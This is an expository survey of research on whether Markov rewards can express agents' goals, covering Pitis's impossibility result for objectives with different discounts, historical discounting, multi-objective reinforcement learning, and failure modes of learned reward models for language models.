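Harsanyi's theorem also assumes that everyone uses the same probabilities. When they don't, two people may both welcome a bet with each other because each expects to win, and their agreement tells an agent little about what is good for them. Pitis would replace their probabilities with the agent's own, at least when the agent is better informed. The impossibility arises even when people agree about every probability, because they can still differ in patience.

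If there were a correct time preference, as there may be correct probabilities, a designer could impose it on every objective, and the weighted sum would be Markov again. Pitis leaves open whether there is one. The comparison with probabilities seems weak, because evidence can show that a forecast was wrong, but it is hard to say what evidence would show that someone is too impatient. Imposing a common discount can also change which behavior is best. In the Procrastinator's Peril, play gives a higher reward than work each day, so under any common discount the agent should play forever. A designer who thinks this is wrong would have to change the rewards too.

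A more radical objection is that rationality does not require the VNM axioms. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) mainly dispute completeness, the requirement that an agent either rank any two options or regard them as equally good. Their example is someone choosing between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security without political freedom. This person may be unable to say which is better. A slightly higher income abroad would probably not settle the choice, even though the person would prefer the higher income to the lower one.

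These preferences violate negative transitivity, one of Pitis's axioms. The person does not prefer moving for the higher income to staying, and does not prefer staying to moving for the lower income. Under the axiom, the person then cannot prefer the higher income to the lower one.

Defenders of completeness warn that such a person can be exploited. They could trade the higher income for staying, then trade staying for the lower income, and end up worse off. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that the person can avoid this by never accepting an option worse than one already turned down. They add that most utility functions are too hard to maximise exactly, so an agent with limited computing power may do better by not trying.

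Pitis had partly anticipated this kind of objection in 2023. He granted that both independence and dynamic consistency are disputed, but replied that the standard reinforcement learning model "is more restrictive than they require". This reply is effective against defenders of Markov rewards, but not against Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, who also reject the standard model, partly because a Markov reward cannot easily express a wish to keep a promise. When AI serves many people, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want it to follow norms that those people negotiate rather than maximise a weighted sum of their preferences.

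The disagreement is narrower in practice than in theory. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept scalar rewards for limited tasks, such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people are willing to trade one value against another. If the values in such a task have different discounts, Pitis's theorem also applies.

### Other goals that need more than a Markov reward

Pitis derives the rule for combining objectives and lets their discounts differ. Skalse and Abate, in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, which also appeared in 2023, do the reverse. They give all objectives the same discount and ask which rules for combining them a single Markov reward can express. They prove that it can express only weighted sums. Except in trivial cases, it cannot express any of these rules:

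- Maximise the most important objective and use the others only to break ties.
- Maximise whichever objective has the lowest score.
- Reach a set threshold on as many objectives as possible.
- Maximise one objective, provided that another reaches a threshold.

Skalse and Abate compare their result to Harsanyi's theorem. Their result is not simply a special case of that theorem, because they consider only the gambles that policies can produce in a given environment, while Harsanyi allows every gamble over the outcomes. Someone who accepts Pitis's axioms has no need for these rules, since Harsanyi's theorem already excludes them.

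Vamplew and Foale (2026) show in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* how such a rule can require memory. An agent receives either (4, 0) or (0, 4) on two objectives, with equal probability, and then chooses which of these to receive next. Its goal is to maximize the lower of its two totals in each run. If it remembers the first reward, it can choose the other and finish with (4, 4). Without that memory, it chooses wrongly half the time, and the lower total averages 2.

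The agent therefore has to keep observing its rewards after training, which may be expensive for a robot whose rewards came from laboratory sensors. A model that predicts the average reward cannot replace these observations, because it would predict (2, 2) in both cases. The procrastinator, by contrast, only has to know whether it has already played.

Risk aversion is harder for a defender of Markov rewards to answer, because it is compatible with the VNM axioms. A cautious agent may prefer a certain total reward of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing. Economists represent this preference by applying a curved function, such as a logarithm, to the total. Skalse and Abate prove that no Markov reward can reproduce any of the standard functions of this kind if the discount factor is at least 0.5, as it nearly always is in practice. Whether a gamble is worth taking can depend on how much reward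 the agent has already collected, so even a single objective with a single discount can require memory.

The proof covers every conceivable sequence of states and actions. If the agent can never return to an earlier state, a Markov reward can sometimes express risk aversion, but the designer would have to know the environment in detail to write it.

Skalse and Abate also consider "modal tasks", which concern what an agent could do as well as what it does. One example is "you should always be able to return to the start state". In any one environment, a designer can list the states from which return is impossible and penalise the agent for entering them. But if a task really depends on what is possible, no ordinary reward function works for it in every environment. The designer therefore has to know the environment in advance, and giving the agent a memory would not change that.

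All of these results depend on what counts as a task. Skalse and Abate define a task as a ranking of all policies, and a reward expresses the task only if it ranks every policy correctly. If a task were just one deterministic policy that depends only on the current state, a Markov reward could always express it by giving 1 for each action the policy prescribes and 0 for any other. Skalse and Abate prefer the stricter definition because agents rarely find the best policy, which is also Pitis's argument against the fixed discount. His 2023 result holds without the stricter definition, however, because in the Procrastinator's Peril a Markov reward cannot make even the best plan optimal.

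Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, use the stricter definition to compare 17 ways of stating an objective. One way counts as at least as expressive as another if, in every environment, it can produce every ranking of policies that the other can. They find none that is both highly expressive and easy to optimise. Several popular alternatives to Markov reward each express something that the others cannot:

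- A reward machine adds a finite memory to the reward. A tiny change in the policy can change its value only slightly, so it cannot express goals that require a sudden jump.
- Linear temporal logic states a goal as a formula that is either true or false of a whole trajectory. In a deterministic environment it cannot put three deterministic policies in strict order.
- Average reward per step ignores any difference that occurs only early in a trajectory.

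Subramani and colleagues consider only fixed discounts and policies that depend on the current state, so their comparison leaves out plans such as playing once and then working. But it does show that memory is not enough for every goal. Suppose a designer wants an outcome to have a probability of at least one half but sees no value in raising it further. Even a utility function over whole trajectories cannot express this, because it rewards every increase in the probability of a better outcome. The goal violates the VNM axioms, and Subramani and colleagues leave open whether the fault is in the goal or the axioms.

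## Adding history and context to the reward

Pitis repairs the combined objective by letting the weights change when the agent acts. The two equations at the end of the impossibility proof then become

w₁γ₁ = w₁′γ_Σ and w₂γ₂ = w₂′γ_Σ

where w₁′ and w₂′ are the new weights. These equations have a solution whatever the discounts are. After each step, the agent multiplies each objective's weight by that objective's own discount factor and divides by the combined discount. An impatient objective therefore loses influence faster than a patient one.

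In the Procrastinator's Peril, both weights start at 1. Pitis sets the combined discount to 1, so after a day of play, play has a weight of 0.5 and work has a weight of 0.9. Working from then on is worth 0.9 × 3.00 = 2.70. Playing once more and then working is worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for the play and 0.9 × 2.70 = 2.43 for the work, or 2.68 in total. Working right away is worth more, so the agent works, as it had planned.

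The new objective is not Markov because the reward for an action depends on the day, and the original state is the same every day. A day of play is worth 0.5 on the first day, 0.25 on the second and 0.125 on the third, while a day of work is worth 0.3, then 0.27, then 0.243. The agent adds up these rewards, and playing once before working forever gives 3.20, the same total as before.

### What the agent has to remember

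The reward becomes Markov again if the state includes the weights. Pitis adds one factor per objective to the state. Each factor starts at 1, and at every step the agent multiplies it by γᵢ/γ_Σ, the objective's discount divided by the combined discount. An objective's current weight is its initial weight times its factor.

This requires much less storage than keeping the whole history. With ten states and four actions, there are up to 40²⁰ histories of twenty steps, or about 10³². An agent with two objectives needs only two extra numbers. These can take infinitely many values, so a lookup table cannot cover them all exactly, but a neural network can take them as inputs. When the discounts are fixed, the factors depend only on how many steps have passed, so the step counter that Bahmani and colleagues use is enough. When the discounts vary with the state and action, the factors also depend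 on what the agent did.

Sutton's reward hypothesis holds on the enlarged state, where the agent again maximises a sum of scalar Markov rewards. But Bowling and colleagues had already shown that the hypothesis is trivially true if the reward may depend on the whole past, so it can always be rescued this way. The harder problem in practice is knowing which history to include. To compute Pitis's factors, the designer needs a separate reward and discount for each objective. Pitis also warns that a state description can be adequate for each objective separately but inadequate once the designer combines them. Testing the objectives one at a time would not reveal this.

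For other goals, designers have to work out the necessary memory case by case. One tool is the reward machine, whose finite memory can record how far the agent has got in a task. In an example from *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (2025), the agent receives a reward of 1 only after reaching a red triangle, then a green object, then a blue object that isn't a triangle. In *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (2026), a language model writes the reward code to fit a user's preference. In one template, the code takes as input the current state, the subtask just finished and the one chosen next. It can penalise certain pairs of consecutive subtasks, but it cannot depend on anything earlier unless the state records it.

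In *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences*, Peng, Tian and Fain (2025) need a different summary of the past because their agent tries to balance its objectives. Their example is a robot taxi with three time intervals before it must recharge. It can complete three rides in neighbourhood A, two in neighbourhood B, or one in each. No weighted sum of the two totals selects one ride in each, but their geometric mean does, since it is 1 for that option and 0 for the others.

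As in Vamplew and Foale's example, the best choice depends on what the agent has already earned. Adding (1, 1) to its totals is better than adding (10, 0) if it starts from nothing, but far worse if it already has (0, 10). Peng and colleagues prove that the agent needs to know only its current state, its totals so far and the time left. They round the totals to a grid to limit the number of cases. For a fixed number of objectives, they prove that the resulting plan is close to optimal if small changes in the totals change the outcome's value only slightly.

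Both methods store roughly one number per objective. Pitis's agent tracks discounts, which it can compute without observing any rewards, whereas Peng and colleagues' agent has to keep observing its rewards even after training. The goal of Peng and colleagues' agent also violates Pareto indifference. A coin toss between (10, 0) and (0, 10) gives each objective the same average as a certain (5, 5), yet the expected geometric mean is 0 for the toss and 5 for the certain outcome. Because Peng and colleagues use one discount for all objectives, their method does not address the conflict in Pitis's theorem.

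### The combined discount

Pitis's repair determines the ratio between the new weights but not their overall size, so it doesn't set the combined discount γ_Σ. He mentions several ways to set it. One is to use the highest individual discount, which is 0.9 in the Procrastinator's Peril. The weight of work then stays at 1, and the weight of play falls to about 0.56 after one day. Another is to make the weights add up to 1 at every step. The combined discount then starts at 0.7, rises to about 0.76 and approaches 0.9, much as the hotel owners' did. A third is to use the veil of ignorance again, but let the agent compare futures together with the histories that led to them.

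All of these produce the same behaviour in the Procrastinator's Peril, because multiplying every weight by the same number does not change which plan is best. The choice matters when someone compares futures that follow different histories or mixes old weights with new ones. Pitis calls the choice a normative question, leaves it unanswered, and warns researchers against "accepting a solution just because it seems to work".

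### Why the first day should not decide everything

The repaired agent is dynamically consistent, so its preferences on the first day determine what it does forever. Economists call this a first-period dictatorship. In the Procrastinator's Peril, the agent plays on the first day and works every day after, though each later self, starting again with equal weights, would also have preferred to play once. This may be acceptable for a procrastinator, but Pitis also considers agents that serve several generations of people, and he argues that a generation "should not be stuck implementing the preferences of our ancestors".

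A single objective could combine the utilities from every moment in a weighted sum. If there are infinitely many moments and every weight is positive, the weights can have a finite total only if they become negligible later on. When utilities are bounded, the utilities from some finite group of early moments then determine the future, which is hardly better.

Ignoring time altogether also fails. An agent that looks for the memoryless policy with the highest long-run average value would work every day, which is worth 3.00 to each day's self. Playing on the first day only would be worth 3.20 to the first self, without making the others worse off. Economists had already proved that no rule can both treat all generations equally and always accept a change that benefits one generation and harms none.

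Pitis therefore proposes two compromises that give up a little dynamic consistency. Under N-step commitment, the agent follows a plan for N steps, then resets its factors to 1 and plans again. The first planner loses little by this because later rewards are discounted. Playing once and then working for 30 days is worth about 3.09 to the first day's self even if nothing afterwards has value, which is already more than working forever is worth. However, the procrastinator will play again every N days.

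The other compromise, historical discounting, is more gradual. At each step the agent mixes the old factor, updated as before, with the weight that the objective has for the current generation:

new factor = η × (old factor × γᵢ/γ_Σ) + (1 − η) × current weight

If η is 1, the first planner's preferences determine every choice, and if η is 0, each choice depends only on the preferences held at that moment. For values in between, the influence of earlier preferences fades over time. If η is high enough, the procrastinator plays once and then works forever, without the periodic relapses of N-step commitment.

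Pitis tests the rule on a procrastinator whose preferences change. Over the first ten days, the agent gradually shifts from valuing constant play to valuing occasional play. The new objective has a discount of 0.9 and rewards a day of play only if the agent has not played recently.

| η | What the agent does | Value to the first day's self |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Plays for 5 days, then every 10 days | 2.635 |
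| 0.5 | Plays for 3 days, then every 10 days | 2.932 |
| 0.9 | Plays once, works for 14 days, then plays every 10 days | 3.105 |
| 0.98 | Plays once, works for 50 days, then plays every 10 days | 3.198 |
| 1 | Plays once, then works forever | 3.200 |

At η = 0.9, the first day's self keeps 97 percent of the best possible value, and the agent still adopts its new habit within about two weeks. This is encouraging, but Pitis measures value only by the first day's preferences, so the example shows how little the first day's self loses but not what later selves gain. At η = 0.98, those later selves wait more than seven weeks for a change they already want. No axiom determines η, so a designer who uses historical discounting must justify a second free parameter besides the combined discount.

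### When the reward comes from human judgments

So far the designer has known each objective's reward, but developers of language models usually have to learn it. They ask people which of two responses is better, train a reward model to predict their answers, and then train the language model to write responses that the reward model scores highly. In a preliminary survey, *Failure Modes of Learning Reward Models for LLMs and Other Sequence Models*, Pitis (2023) divides the ways this can go wrong into misspecified models, ambiguous preferences and misgeneralisation.

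A reward model is misspecified if its form cannot fit the preferences it is supposed to represent. For example, if a group prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no assignment of scores can reproduce all three preferences. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) suggests that representing human preferences with a reward at all "might be unwarranted", citing work by Bowling and colleagues, by Skalse and Abate, and by others.

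Preferences are ambiguous when it is unclear what people are judging. In a poker example from the survey, two players bet heavily before the shared cards appear. One holds a pair of aces and the other holds a seven and a two, one of the worst starting hands, but the second player wins. The winner played better if people are judging the result, but the player with the aces did if they are judging the decision. A language model that uses software tools raises the same problem when a risky command happens to work. The reckless driver in the 2019 paper is an earlier example of this problem, but developers now train real systems on such comparisons.

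Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, study what happens when researchers are wrong about how people compare two clips of behaviour. Most algorithms assume that people compare the reward collected in each clip, but people may instead judge by regret, meaning how far the behaviour falls short of the best available. If so, the algorithm learns how good each action is relative to the best one, and researchers mistake this for the reward.

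Misgeneralisation occurs when a reward model predicts preferences well on its training data but badly on the responses that the language model later learns to produce. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) still lists this problem, with long-winded responses and confident falsehoods as possible symptoms. Fluri and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, prove that a sufficiently low expected error on test data does guarantee a good policy in the worst case. But for any fixed level of error, they show that some realistic data distributions still allow a bad one. Penalising the language model for moving far from its starting point, a common precaution, does not remove the problem. Small design choices matter too, as Razin and colleagues (2025) found in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*

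### Stating the context first

*Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (Pitis, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) addresses one source of ambiguity in preference judgments, which is missing context. The better answer to a medical question may depend on whether the person asking is a doctor, but the people comparing answers often don't know. On some comparisons, annotators agree with one another only about 65 percent of the time. Pitis and colleagues propose identifying the context first, then judging the responses in that context.

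Missing context resembles the procrastinator's missing history, though Pitis does not make this comparison himself. In both cases, preferences look inconsistent because the description of the situation omits something they depend on. Context is harder to add than history. An agent can record its own past, and Pitis's formula specifies which numbers to keep, but someone has to state or guess what a user wants.

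Pitis and colleagues separate the two sources of error. Let Δ be the true difference in value between two responses and Δ̂ the model's estimate. If the true context is c and the model guesses ĉ, then

|Δ − Δ̂| ≤ |Δ_c − Δ̂_c| + |Δ̂_c − Δ̂_ĉ|

The first term on the right is the model's error when it has the correct context. The second is how much its estimate changes when it uses the guessed context instead. A very specific context makes the first term small but is hard to guess. In the extreme case, the context is "the preferred response is this one", and finding it would be as hard as writing the response. The inequality shows that if a model judges well in a known context, the remaining problem is to find the context. It is only an upper bound, so it does not prove that two steps are better than one.

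Making contexts explicit also lets designers choose how to combine them. Standard training implicitly uses the Borda rule, which ranks a response by how often it would win a comparison. The approach of Pitis and colleagues lets designers instead average a response's value over the possible contexts, weighting each context by its probability. This can protect a minority for whom a popular answer would be very harmful. Shapira, Xiong and Singh, in *Multi-Objective and Pluralist Human Alignment of AI Models*, similarly worry that fitting one reward model to everyone reduces real disagreement to a "majoritarian compromise".

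To test whether models use context, Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo create more than 20,000 examples in which changing the context reverses the preference. One prompt asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. A student in a nutrition class should get the response about vitamins and history, while a student entering a business competition should get the one about sales. Some contexts are scenarios like these, and others are short criteria. A model that ignores the context scores about 50 percent, the same as guessing. In a small check, people agreed with the intended answers at least 95 percent of the time.

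Pitis and colleagues then fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter reward model on about 34,000 examples from their own datasets and an existing one. They also tested it on Multifaceted Bench, a benchmark from other researchers that uses instructions to the language model as context.

| Model, given the context | Criteria | Scenarios | Multifaceted Bench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral reward model (7B), before fine-tuning | 86.7% | 74.9% | 67.9% |
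| The same model, after fine-tuning | 98.5% | 96.2% | 78.7% |
| Llama 3 Instruct (70B) | 92.5% | 81.1% | 68.7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 90.1% | 74.8% | 64.0% |

The first two columns overstate the fine-tuned model's ability, because its training examples came from the same process as the test. The gain of about 11 points on Multifaceted Bench is better evidence that it learned to use context in general. However, these results are from 2024, and all of the models are now several generations old.

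Some of the models failed to follow even blunt instructions. Pitis and colleagues told them that they were looking for bad examples and should rate poor responses higher. On one dataset, the smaller Llama 3 Instruct model still chose the ordinarily better response 86.5 percent of the time. The fine-tuned model made this mistake 29.3 percent of the time.

The most informative test used real human choices from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. Without context, the fine-tuned model predicted 77.2 percent of the choices. Accuracy rose only to 78.1 percent when GPT-4 guessed a context from the prompt and the two responses, but to 90.9 percent when GPT-4 was also shown the person's choice. A developer would not know that choice in advance, so most of the possible gain depends on inferring the context better.

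A user's earlier choices can help a model predict which responses that user will prefer. Pitis and colleagues invented five user profiles and had GPT-4 Turbo choose responses on behalf of each. Without a profile, the fine-tuned model matched 52.8 percent of these choices on average. With a profile inferred from two earlier choices, it matched 63.7 percent, and with one inferred from 32 choices, it matched 76.2 percent, close to the 80.3 percent it reached with the true profile. The experiment did not test whether a model can keep up with a real person's changing preferences, because the users were simulated, their preferences were fixed, and each conversation had only one turn.
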